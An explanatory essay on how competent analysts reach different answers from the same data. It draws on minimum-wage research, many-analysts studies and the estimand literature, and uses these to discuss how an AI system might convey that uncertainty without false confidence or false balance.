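# How AI should answer empirical questions whose answers depend on analytic choices

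## When the same data support different answers

An empirical question is one that observation can in principle settle, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment or whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Data are rarely enough on their own, because researchers must also decide which records to keep, which comparisons to make and which statistical model to fit. Competent researchers who decide differently can reach different answers. When a member of the public asks an AI system such a question, it can give one of these answers, give several, or say that nobody knows. The right response depends on how much the answers differ and why.

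Suppose a county raises its minimum wage, and employment there falls by 1% over the next year. Employment might have fallen or grown anyway, so an analyst needs to estimate what would have happened without the increase. She compares the county with its neighbours, which didn't change their minimum wages. Employment in those counties fell by 3%, so her county did 2 percentage points better, and the wage increase seems to have increased employment. A colleague compares the county with the whole nation, where employment grew by 2%. The county did 3 points worse, so the wage increase seems to have reduced employment. Both analysts used the same figures for the county and did the arithmetic correctly, but they reached opposite conclusions because they chose different comparisons.

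Both comparisons are reasonable. Neighbouring counties share weather, customers and the fortunes of local industries. But if a restaurant chain reacts to the wage rise by opening its next branch just over the county line, the rise has changed employment next door too, and the neighbours no longer show what would have happened without it. The nation is too large for one county's policy to affect, but it may have had a boom in industries that the county doesn't have.

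An *analytic choice* is any decision an analyst makes while analysing data, such as which comparison group to use. A *specification* is one complete set of these choices, and it yields one *estimate*, here +2 or −3 points. A *verdict* is the conclusion in words, such as "the rise cost jobs". A *defensible analysis* is a specification that answers the question asked and that informed critics could not dismiss as an error. Comparing July with December would not be defensible, because it would count the end of the tourist season as an effect of the wage.

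Economists disagree about which places to compare when estimating how minimum wages affect jobs. Dube, Lester and Reich, in *Minimum Wage Effects Across State Borders*, compared every pair of adjoining US counties on opposite sides of a state line from 1990 to 2006 and found no job losses in restaurants and other low-wage work. They argued that older comparisons found spurious losses because they ignored local conditions. Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2023), in *What's Across the Border?*, also compared places within one local economy, but replaced the county pairs with commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. With commuting zones, the finding of no effect on restaurant jobs no longer held. *What's Across the Border?* attributes the earlier result to pairs whose two counties belong to different zones. Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024) replied in *Restaurant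 Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities* that the 2023 study had also changed the source of the employment data, and so had changed two analytic choices at once.

The argument continues in Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (2026), which uses the newer research designs that Dube's side recommends and still disputes the result. According to City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), a think-tank commentary on the paper, the estimated job losses depend on how much weight large states get, and they grow if the analyst drops California and New York or counts all states equally. The commentary also warns that some of the declines may have begun before the wage rises did, in which case the new estimates would overstate the losses.

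### What a confidence interval leaves out

Researchers' standard ways of expressing how sure they are of an estimate don't cover the problem in the county.

An *effect size*, such as the +2 or −3 points, is how big a difference or relationship is. Minimum wage researchers often prefer an elasticity, the percentage change in employment that goes with each 1% rise in workers' pay. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, ran 32 specifications and got elasticities from −0.29 to +0.26. For a 10% rise in pay, the range is from 2.9% fewer jobs to 2.6% more.

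A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that allows for sampling error, the chance variation in which people or firms end up in the data. If researchers drew many fresh samples and repeated the same analysis on each, about 95% of the usual 95% intervals would contain the true value, provided that the analysis itself was sound. Suppose the employment figures come from a survey of employers and each estimate has a margin of 1 point either way. The comparison with the neighbours then gives an interval of +1 to +3, and the comparison with the nation gives −4 to −2, so the two don't overlap. Surveying four times as many employers would halve the margins and shrink the intervals to +1.5 to +2.5 and −3.5 to −2.5. Both analysts would be more confident, but their estimates would still be 5 points apart.

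In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, one of the papers that started this subject, the economist Edward Leamer (1983) split the variance of an estimate into sampling uncertainty, S, and misspecification uncertainty, M, which comes from the chance that the analysis itself is biased. The total variance is S + M. More data shrink S towards zero but don't change M. In the county example, a margin of error of 1 point corresponds to a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about half a point. If an analyst judges that a poor comparison group would typically throw the estimate off by 2.5 points, the total uncertainty is √(0.5² + 2.5²), or about 2.55 points. Quadrupling the survey halves the standard error, but the total only falls to √(0.25² + 2.5²), or about 2.51 points. Leamer's own illustration was a roomful of volunteers measuring the width of a coin with rulers. Past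 a certain point, a micrometer would help more than additional volunteers.

The data contain no information about the size of M, as Leamer pointed out, so the analyst has to estimate it by judgement. Running many specifications and seeing how much the results vary (a multiverse analysis) gives a rough idea of M, but it would not reveal a bias that all the specifications share.

*Statistical significance* has the same limitation. By convention, a result is significant if, with no real effect, a result at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time. A tiny effect can be significant in a large enough sample. In the county, both estimates are significant, in opposite directions. The 5% figure also holds only if the analyst chose one test beforehand. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments with no real effect. The simulated researcher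 could make four common choices: pick between two outcome measures, add subjects if the first result was not significant, adjust for gender or not, and drop one of three experimental conditions. The paper named such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". With all four available, 61% of the simulated experiments gave at least one significant result.

A different measure, the *interquartile range*, is useful for describing disagreement between specifications. It is the span of the middle half of the results, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. If eight analysts estimate the wage effect at −3, −1, −1, 0, 0, +1, +1 and +2 points, the interquartile range runs from −1 to +1. It shows where the bulk of the answers lie, with little influence from any one extreme estimate, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

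### Four reasons why answers differ

Sometimes there is too little data. With a survey of 30 employers, both analysts might report intervals 20 points wide, and their estimates would be compatible. This is the ordinary sampling problem, and a larger survey solves it.

Often the analysts have answered different questions without noticing. In the minimum wage dispute, as City Journal's commentary describes it, Dube measures employment relative to population, which makes sense if people leave a state for unrelated reasons. But if the wage rise itself drives people away, dividing by population removes part of the effect, and the estimated losses grow when Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez leave the division out. Whether the share of residents with a job fell and whether the number of jobs fell are different questions, and their correct answers can differ. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman recount a similar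 dispute in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* One team analysed three data sets and concluded that any link between digital technology use and adolescents' well-being is small. Another team found a substantial negative link in the same data sets, but for girls and for social media in particular. Part of that disagreement goes away once somebody writes down the exact quantity under study, which statisticians call the estimand.

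Some disagreement usually remains, because people who agree on the question can still defend different methods, as the two analysts in the county do. Maziarz, in *Conflicting results and statistical malleability*, argues that studies with different but plausible designs can conflict without anyone having made a mistake or cheated. More data of the same kind won't help, however large the sample. Econometricians call this an identification problem, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, holds that such problems often matter more than sampling error. Better evidence can help. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* credits real and natural experiments, more than sensitivity checks of the kind Leamer wanted, with making economics more believable since 1983. That is probably right in general, but comparing counties across a border is one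 such design, and it has not ended the argument about wages.

Finally, people can agree on every number and still disagree about what to do. Suppose everyone accepts that the minimum wage rise eliminated 1% of jobs and raised the pay of the remaining low-wage workers by 8%. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much weight a person gives to the workers who lost their jobs, which a regression can't determine. Values can also affect how much evidence a person requires, though not how many jobs were lost. Manski borrows from philosophy the idea of inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Someone who thinks overlooking job losses is the worse mistake may reasonably act on weaker evidence of them.

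### What "underdetermined" means here

A question is *underdetermined*, as the term is used here, when defensible analyses of the available data give materially different answers. Of the reasons above, only the clash of defensible methods meets this definition. Thin data make an answer imprecise. A vague question needs sharpening before anyone can tell whether the data determine its answer, and data alone can't settle a dispute about values. Real disputes mix these problems, and the minimum wage literature has all of them.

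Philosophers also use the word "underdetermination" for a bigger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* starts with someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. You can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples, but you know they didn't buy six oranges. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, argued that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis by itself, only together with many background assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists therefore can't tell from the failure alone which of these to give up. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, with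 a planet they named Vulcan, but it turned out not to exist. W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. A related argument holds that for any body of evidence there may be rival theories that fit it equally well.

The strongest philosophical thesis of underdetermination holds that all evidence *necessarily* underdetermines any scientific theory. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, rejects this as "little more than speculation" resting on a poor account of how induction works. The county example does not depend on how that debate is resolved. If every question were underdetermined, the word would be no use for sorting questions. The narrower sense applies to one question, given one body of data at one time. Many questions are not underdetermined in this sense, and those that are can stop being so when better data arrive.

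### Two ways to get the answer wrong

Suppose a resident of the county asks a chatbot whether the wage rise led to job losses there, and it replies: "Yes. The increase reduced employment by 3%, with a margin of error of 1 point." This is *false confidence*, stating one answer as settled when defensible analyses disagree. If anything, the margin of error makes the reply worse, because it seems to disclose the uncertainty but leaves out the comparison that reverses the sign. Manski calls this habit in policy research "incredible certitude", and he calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes". A second chatbot that announced a gain of 2% with equal assurance would create an example of the latter.

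Suppose the resident now asks about a campaign leaflet claiming that the wage rise wiped out a third of the county's jobs. The chatbot replies, "Economists are divided on this. Some find that minimum wages destroy jobs, while others find no effect, so it is hard to say." Both claims about economists are true, but the answer is *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. The chatbot should say that the leaflet is wrong, because the defensible estimates run from −3 to +2 points and none is close to a loss of a third.

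So the same data can leave one question about the county open and settle another. A system that hedges whenever the minimum wage comes up, because the topic is controversial, will avoid the mistake about the 3% but make the one about the leaflet.

### Why political questions are more exposed

Analysts can make choices that favour the result they want without cheating. Simmons and colleagues attribute this to the combination of ambiguity about how best to analyse the data and a desire for a particular result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, added that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem, if different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis. Political questions tend to involve both ambiguity and a preferred result. Governments seldom assign wages or immigrants at random, so analysts have many choices to make,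 and they often care how the answer comes out.

Leamer showed how much an answer can depend on the choice of variables, using murder rates and executions in 44 US states around 1950. A regression that included every variable on his list implied that each execution deterred 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined researchers with different outlooks, who each treat certain variables as essential and feel free to drop or combine the rest. A "right winger", who insists only on the variables that measure punishment, always finds deterrence, with estimates from 0.86 to 22.56 murders deterred per execution. A "bleeding heart", who insists on the economic variables instead, can get anything from 25.59 murders deterred per execution to 12.37 additional murders. Leamer concluded that no inference about deterrence from these data deserved belief.

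The same pattern appears among real researchers. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) re-examined a many-analysts study, in which independent teams receive the same data and question, and focused on 42 teams with a stated view on immigration. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raises support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. For each percentage point of immigrants in the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 points on average. The teams' opinions weren't randomly assigned, so the gap can't prove that opinion drove the analysis. But a chatbot that relies on a single study of such a question may be passing on the political views of the researchers.

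## How much results vary between competent analysts

The example of the two analysts in the county shows that competent people can disagree, but it doesn't show how often or by how much, which many-analysts studies can measure. The best known of these is the study of immigration and welfare that Miao, Pritchard and Zou later re-examined.

### Seventy-three teams on immigration and welfare

Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The hypothesis is old and influential. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser, for example, used it to explain why Europe and North America have such different welfare states.

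The teams worked with the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether the government should provide things like pensions and health care. The data covered six such questions in 31 mostly rich countries, with up to five survey years between 1985 and 2016. The organisers added two measures of immigration: immigrants' share of the population (the stock) and the change in that share (the flow). They tried to remove the usual motives for finding something striking by making every researcher who finished a co-author, whatever the team found, and by having each team hand in its plan before running its analysis. Of the researchers, 83% had taught courses in data analysis, and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method.

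One team stopped after deciding that the data could not test the hypothesis, and another team's models produced no numerical results. The remaining 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates, with 1 to 124 per team. When each team is weighted equally, a quarter of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 16.9% were significant in the opposite direction, and the rest were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

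The teams also gave 89 verdicts in words, with 16 teams giving separate verdicts for the stock and the flow of immigrants. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 verdicts (60.7%), supported it in 23 (25.8%) and called it untestable with these data in 12 (13.5%). The paper prints 28.5% for the supporting verdicts, which doesn't match its own count. A rejection generally meant that a team had found no clear effect, not that immigration increases support for welfare.

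Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They read every model and listed 166 decisions, of which 107 were common enough to analyse. The design decisions accounted for 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' own characteristics for at most 1.2%. After every adjustment, 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained.

That figure does not measure how much the teams disagreed. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) puts the variance between teams at only 11.2% of the total. The rest was within teams, most of which ran a separate model for each survey question and each measure of immigration. A team can find different results for pensions and health care without contradicting itself. Of the variance between teams, 82.4% was unexplained, or about 9% of the total variance.

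The method was also unlikely to explain all the variance. As a benchmark, the organisers simulated 2,304 models that differed only in their analytic choices, which were combined systematically. Even then, 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance. Much of the remainder probably comes from the way choices combine. For instance, dropping a country may matter only when the analyst also controls for national income. The real teams' decisions formed 5,565 possible pairs, but the data could support only about 20 terms in the regression.

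"Unexplained" here means that someone who read a team's description of its methods could not have predicted its answer, not that the answer was random. Knowing how expert the team was would not have helped. On this analysis, neither would knowing its attitude to immigration, although later researchers dispute that.

### Whether the effects were large enough to matter

Most of the estimates were small, however. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90% of them lay between −0.037 and +0.037 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average, so an estimate of −0.037 means that one more unit of immigration goes with a drop in support of under 4% of that distance.

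On a bell curve, a drop of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to a little below the 49th percentile. A drop of 0.2, the conventional benchmark for a "small" effect, would move the same person to the 42nd. The estimated drop is for a change of one standard deviation in the immigration measure, and a country can change by more than that. If the relationship is linear, a change of three standard deviations would give an effect of about 0.11, around half the benchmark for "small".

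Estimates this close to zero could be statistically significant because the survey had tens of thousands of respondents. One team can get a significant −0.02 and another a significant +0.02, and they will reach opposite conclusions even though both estimates are almost zero. Mathur and colleagues also used meta-analysis, a set of methods for combining results, to estimate how much of the spread was sampling error. After excluding that error, they estimated that 90% of the underlying effects would lie within ±0.014.

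Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al*, conceded much of this. They wrote that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes, and asked readers to interpret the original findings with that in mind. They did not withdraw the point about verdicts. The share of a team's results that were statistically significant explained 25% of the variation in verdicts, far more than any other variable, so the teams had relied on significance when reaching them. Because a paper's verdict usually becomes its headline, a reader of the published literature would have seen the full disagreement.

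I think both sides are right, but about different questions. These data leave open whether immigration reduces support for welfare at all, so a chatbot that repeated the verdict of one of the 23 supporting analyses would be overconfident. There is much less doubt about whether the reduction is large, because nearly every analysis found that it isn't. A chatbot that reported only that "73 teams could not agree" would leave out this agreement, which is the most useful thing they found. But all the teams used the same surveys, and comparisons between countries may share a bias that no choice of model removes. Twelve of the verdicts were that these data can't test the hypothesis.

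### One task, three times over

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, looked for the stage of the work at which analysts diverge. They had 146 research teams do the same task three times, with less freedom each time. The teams estimated how much eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed the chance of working full time among people born in Mexico. DACA is a 2012 US programme that gave some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children a renewable two-year right to work.

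In the first round, teams could use the American Community Survey, a large government survey, more or less as they liked. In the second, the organisers specified who belonged in the affected group and whom to compare them with. In the third, they also gave teams a pre-cleaned data set with the groups marked. The figures below are in percentage points, except in the last column. The ranges and medians give more weight to more precise estimates.

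| Round | What the organisers fixed | Interquartile range | Median estimate | Median standard error | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question and data source | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 78% |
| 2 | Also the two groups to compare | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 60% |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 64% |

The organisers expected the range to shrink each time, but in the second round it grew, seemingly mainly because most researchers did not follow the new instructions exactly. Fewer than a third matched the definition of the affected group in every detail. Some errors were tiny, such as including people who arrived at 16 when the rule said before their 16th birthday. Others were bigger. For example, the definition covered people who had finished high school or were veterans, but a few researchers selected non-veterans instead of veterans, probably because they misread the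 survey's codes.

The researchers who matched the definition tended to get larger estimates, while the others stayed near the estimates from round one. The results therefore formed two clusters, so the middle half of the estimates covered a wider range than it would have with a single cluster. In round three, everyone had the same correctly defined groups, and most of the estimates moved to the higher cluster.

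The fall from 3.1 to 2.4 points was not statistically significant, so this is only suggestive evidence that shared cleaning brings agreement. Estimates in the third and final round still ranged from −81 to +65 points. But the study does show how much variation can arise before anyone fits a model. Researchers submitted 333 different sets of control variables across 435 analyses, and Huntington-Klein and Portner found that the choice made little difference to the estimates. Readers can usually see the controls in a published paper but seldom the cleaning, so an AI system that judges a study by its methods section may be checking the wrong part.

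Individual researchers' estimates were not consistently high or low across rounds. The correlation between a researcher's estimates in the first and second rounds was under 0.2, and between the first and third it was close to zero.

### A hundred findings picked at random

Both of these studies examined a single question, and organisers may prefer questions on which they expect analysts to disagree. If so, many-analysts studies would make research look less reliable than it is. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) addressed this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. In a stratified sample, researchers divide the literature into groups and draw at random from each, so that no one type of study dominates. The results can serve as a rough base rate for published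 work, which the immigration study can't provide.

From each study, the organisers took one claim that an effect exists in a certain direction. At least five analysts per claim received the original data and reported the single result they thought best. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

To compare results, the organisers converted them where possible to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, a *d* of 0.05 is three quarters of a point and a *d* of 0.2 is 3 points. Only 34% of the reanalyses landed within 0.05 of the original result, and 57% landed within 0.2. The 0.05 threshold is strict, because if the original effect was 0.43, the median, a reanalysis that found 0.37 would fall outside it even though hardly anyone would draw a different conclusion.

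The conclusions held up better. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Every analyst agreed with the original on 34 of the 100 claims, but no more than half did on another 20.

Reanalyses agreed with the original more often for experiments than for observational studies, in which researchers don't assign anyone to a treatment. The conclusion was the same in 82% of reanalyses of experiments and 69% of reanalyses of observational studies, but the effect size was within 0.05 of the original in only 44% and 28%. The difference between the two kinds of study makes sense because an experiment's design settles the main comparison before any data exist, whereas someone analyzing a survey still has to choose one.

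Analysts who rated themselves as experts agreed with the original results no more often than other analysts did. Agreement was also no higher with larger samples than with smaller ones, and the analyses that peer evaluators gave the top grade were no closer to the original results than the rest.

The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original studies. The original researchers may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts may have favoured small ones, or both. Aczel and colleagues suggest that preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to an analysis in advance, would reduce this bias but not the variation in results between analysts. It stops researchers from picking the analysis with the most flattering result, but the analysis they commit to is still only one of several reasonable options.

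The true rate of agreement could be lower than 74%, because the organisers left out studies whose data they couldn't get or whose published numbers they couldn't reproduce. The analysts had also seen the original paper, which may have led them to use similar methods. The true rate could also be higher, because some analysts may have wanted to find something new or made mistakes.

Opposite results were rare here and common in the immigration study. The size of the effects probably explains much of the difference. An analyst has to change a lot to push a best estimate of 0.43 below zero, but almost any change can flip the sign of an estimate of 0.01.

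### How much wider the margin of error should be

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of the variation between analysts to accompany the standard error. This *nonstandard error* is the interquartile range of the estimates that different teams get from the same data. It would be zero if all the teams agreed on one best analysis.

"Nonstandard Errors" reports the results of 164 finance teams who tested the same six hypotheses on 17 years of trading records for a European stock index future. One hypothesis was that market efficiency, roughly how unpredictable prices are, had not changed over time. The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points, a range the paper calls the nonstandard error. The typical standard error was 2.5 points. The middle half of a bell curve is 1.35 standard errors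 wide, so sampling error alone would give a range of about 3.4 points, half of what the teams produced. According to a summary by the Stockholm School of Economics, where two of the project's coordinators work, teams found statistically significant effects in both directions for each of the six hypotheses.

The spread was smaller for questions that needed fewer decisions, such as whether a market share had gone up or down. It was also smaller among papers whose results others could reproduce from the code, and among papers that peer evaluators rated highly. Feedback from those evaluators reduced it further. Huntington-Klein and Portner found that peer review did not reduce the spread, but their reviewers were other participants and most researchers chose not to revise. The finance teams underestimated how much their results would differ, so an author's confidence is a poor guide to how much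 other analysts' results would vary.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, turned the same idea into a multiplier. Let σ² be the variance from sampling and τ² the variance between analyses. The multiplier is

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

and it gives the number by which to multiply a standard error so that it covers both. This is Leamer's S + M again, with the spread between analysts standing in for M. In the county example, the total uncertainty was 2.55 points and the standard error 0.5, so H is about 5.

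Across five hypotheses from three many-analysts studies, H ranged from 1.72 to 12.69, with a median of 4.08. The highest value came from a study of red cards in football and fell to 2.72 without two outliers. Holzmeister and colleagues cautiously concluded from the evidence as a whole that standard errors and confidence intervals should be about twice as large.

A significant result is much less likely to be right if the standard errors should have been twice as large. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 300 are true, and their tests detect 90% of true effects and give false alarms 5% of the time. They will get 270 correct positives and 35 false ones, so a significant result is right 89% of the time. If H is 2 and they ignore it, the false alarm rate rises to about 33% and they detect only 74% of true effects. They then get about 222 correct positives and 229 false ones, so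 a significant result is right 49% of the time. A result counts as right here if the hypothesis is true on average across the reasonable ways of testing it, not just for the one the researchers used.

Holzmeister and colleagues warn against adopting a fixed multiplier on so little evidence, and the other studies support them. Their formula for H gives roughly 2.2 for the market efficiency hypothesis, if one estimates the spread from the interquartile range. For the DACA task it gives about 3.4 in the first round and 1.4 in the third. H is a ratio to the standard error, so part of that fall reflects the larger standard errors in the later rounds, which used far fewer people, rather than closer agreement. For the same reason, a study with millions of records can have a very high H even if its analysts differ little in practical terms.

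### What to expect of an unfamiliar finding

When a user asks an AI system about a social science finding that, as far as the system can tell, nobody has reanalysed or replicated, the random sample of 100 studies offers the best starting point. The chance that another competent analyst would reach the same conclusion from the same data is about three in four. It is closer to four in five for an experiment and seven in ten for an observational study. An analyst who disagreed would most likely conclude that the data show no clear effect. These odds apply only to claims that an effect exists, because the sample contained only claims of that kind.

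The system should be less sure of an effect's size than of its direction. Suppose an observational study reports a *d* of 0.40 for a mentoring programme, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.60. Doubling the interval's width gives a range from roughly 0 to 0.80. The true figure is also more likely to be below 0.40 than above it, since reanalyses tend to find smaller effects and studies with new data find smaller ones still. Holzmeister and colleagues note that in large replication projects in psychology and economics, effects averaged only about half their published size. The system could fairly tell the user that the programme probably helps, that the benefit may be well below the reported figure, and that an analyst could reasonably find no clear benefit.

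Analysts can agree on a finding that is wrong. If the families who signed up for mentoring were already more motivated, and the survey didn't measure motivation, five analysts could all credit the programme with a benefit it didn't cause.

The system should raise these odds if the study has working code or asks a simple question that takes few steps to answer. A large sample or a distinguished author is only a weak reason to raise them. The system should lower them when the estimate is close to zero, when the hypothesis leaves its key terms undefined, or when the evidence comes from comparing countries. Research on immigration and support for welfare has all three problems, and a single significant result there is weak evidence of even the direction of the effect.

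## Fixing the exact question before comparing answers

Analysts can seem to disagree about the facts when they have answered different questions, as in the minimum wage dispute. Before an AI system compares published answers, it has to work out which question each one answers and which question the user meant.

In *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart argued that every quantitative study should state its estimand, the exact quantity under study, in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. The researcher first chooses a quantity that makes sense for a single unit, such as one person or one football match, and a target population over which to average it. She then states what figure she can observe and what must be true for it to equal the average she wants. "The coefficient on skin tone in my regression" is not an estimand in this sense, because adding another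 variable changes what the coefficient measures.

### One sentence, three questions

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned than to light-skinned players. A red card sends the player off for the rest of the match. The question has at least three readings, even though it sounds precise.

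On the descriptive reading, *Y* is 1 if a player got a red card in a match and 0 if he didn't. The estimand is the average of *Y* among dark-skinned players minus the average among light-skinned players. If dark-skinned players play in defence more often, and defenders get more red cards, the resulting difference is part of the answer, and an analyst who adjusts for position removes it.

The causal reading is about discrimination, meaning whether the referee would have acted differently if the same player had committed the same foul with lighter skin. The effect is *Y*(dark) − *Y*(light), the difference between two possible outcomes for one player in one match. For a dark-skinned player, only the first outcome is observed, so the analyst has to estimate the second from light-skinned players. She must assume that players who match on characteristics such as position and age also commit equally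 bad fouls. If they don't, the result is not a measure of discrimination, even if she calculated it correctly.

On the predictive reading, the question is whether knowing a player's skin tone helps forecast who will get a red card. An analyst can then include any variable that improves the forecast, such as the number of goals a player scores. On the causal reading, controlling for goals would bias the estimate, because a player who has been sent off can't score, which makes his goal count partly a result of the red card.

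The target population also matters. These players were in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and an answer for them may not hold in amateur or women's football.

### What happened when one pair of researchers fixed the question

The teams had records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, with skin tone rated from photographs on a scale from very light to very dark. They reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card at the two ends of that scale. Because red cards are rare, an odds ratio here is almost the same as a ratio of rates. If very light-skinned players got 4 red cards per 1,000 matches, the median estimate of 1.31 would mean about 5.2 for very dark-skinned players. The lowest estimate, 0.89, would mean 3.6, and the highest, 2.93, would mean 11.6. Twenty teams found a significant positive relationship, nine found no significant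 relationship, and none found a significant negative one. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither their expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their methods explained the spread in estimates.

In 2021 the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued that the vague question was the main cause. In the teams' reports they found the three readings above and a fourth approach, in which some teams tried unorthodox methods to add variety to the collection. Most reports were too unclear for them to sort every team by its reading, so they could not test their argument directly. They instead chose the discrimination reading and ran every combination of the choices they considered reasonable for it. Age, height and weight could each be left out, included as a straight line or included as a curve. Position could be left out or included with 5 or 12 categories. The models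 could include the player's club, his league's country or neither, and could include or leave out his share of victories. That makes 3⁵ × 2 = 486 regressions. None of them included goals, for the reason given above.

The table compares the spread of their results with the spread of the original teams' results. The figures in the second row come from the teams' published estimates.

| Estimates | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation |
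|---|---|---|
| All 29 teams | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| 27 teams, without the two highest estimates | 1.31 | 0.18 |
| 10 teams that clearly studied discrimination | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| 486 regressions on discrimination | 1.28 | 0.06 |

The reanalysis supports the argument, though less strongly than the fall from 0.45 to 0.06 suggests. Most of that fall comes from removing two teams with very imprecise estimates, one of which had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. The further drop to 0.10 among teams that clearly had the same question in mind is better evidence, but it comes from only ten teams.

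Some of the 486 regressions answered the descriptive question because they had no control variables, and their results fell in the same narrow range as the others. Confusion between the descriptive and causal readings therefore can't explain much of the original spread. More of it probably came from the predictive and exploratory models, unusual statistical methods and mistakes. Auspurg and Brüderl used one cleaned data set, so their regressions could not capture the differences in data preparation found in the DACA task, as they acknowledged.

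Fixing the question barely changed how often results were statistically significant. All 486 estimates were above 1, but only 68% were significant, compared with 69% of teams' results in the original study. Analysts who judged the hypothesis by significance alone would still have split about two to one.

The closer agreement also didn't show that referees discriminate. The data don't include how long each player was on the pitch or how often he fouled. Omitting a factor biases the estimate by the effect of skin tone on that factor multiplied by the factor's effect on red cards. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that correlations of about 0.1 and 0.05 for these two relationships would make a typical estimate non-significant, and they thought such a factor probably exists. They also found that darker-skinned players got fewer yellow cards, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias among referees.

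Silberzahn and colleagues wrote that the data could not identify causal relations, and the original analysts were also cautious about causes. In a survey at the end, the analysts' agreement on a seven-point scale averaged 5.3 for "positive relationship, cause unknown" and 3.4 for "positive relationship, likely caused by referee bias". A chatbot could fairly tell a user that darker-skinned players in these leagues got somewhat more red cards and that the data don't show why.

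### When a clearer question is still not clear enough

In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problem by wording the question more tightly. They asked 16 groups whether marital status influences the incidence of heart disease and stroke, and told them to compare never-married people with married people living with their partner. "Incidence" means new cases, so the organisers expected every group to follow healthy people over time. Ten groups did, but the other six wholly or partly used snapshots, which count everyone in the survey at one moment who has ever had the disease.

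The groups that followed people over time got ratios from 0.95 to 1.31, where a ratio above 1 means more disease among the never-married. The groups that used a snapshot of people at one point in time got 0.72 to 1.02. To test whether the design explained this difference, one team ran both kinds of analysis with the same definitions, control variables and type of regression. The snapshot ratio was 0.76 and the follow-up ratio was 1.10, though the interval around the follow-up ratio included 1, meaning no difference. When the team ran the follow-up analysis with each of the 14 sets of control variables that the groups had chosen, the ratio only ranged from 1.10 to 1.16.

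Kowall and colleagues suggest that deaths explain the reversal. Never-married men are more likely to die after a heart attack or stroke, so fewer of those who have had one are alive to be counted at a single point in time, which makes the never-married look healthier. It is sensible to ask either who is living with heart disease or who develops it, but only the second question fits what the organisers asked.

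The methodologist and blogger tpmorris argued in *Many analyses* that it is misleading to describe differences in the estimand as differences in analysis. On this view, comparing two analyses is informative only if they target the same estimand, could give different answers, and leave some doubt about which to trust if their answers differ. The analyses in many-analysts studies often don't target the same estimand.

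Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, treat the confusion as a finding in itself. Analysts in these studies often know their subject well but have trouble turning that knowledge into a precise estimand. Ordinary published research has the same weakness, but it is harder to see there. They value many-analysts studies more for what they reveal about current practice than for their answers to the question. tpmorris reports, without being persuaded, a related suggestion from the statistician Sabine Hoffmann that results belong together if they would lead to the same headline, because the public will read "skin tone affects red cards" in each case.

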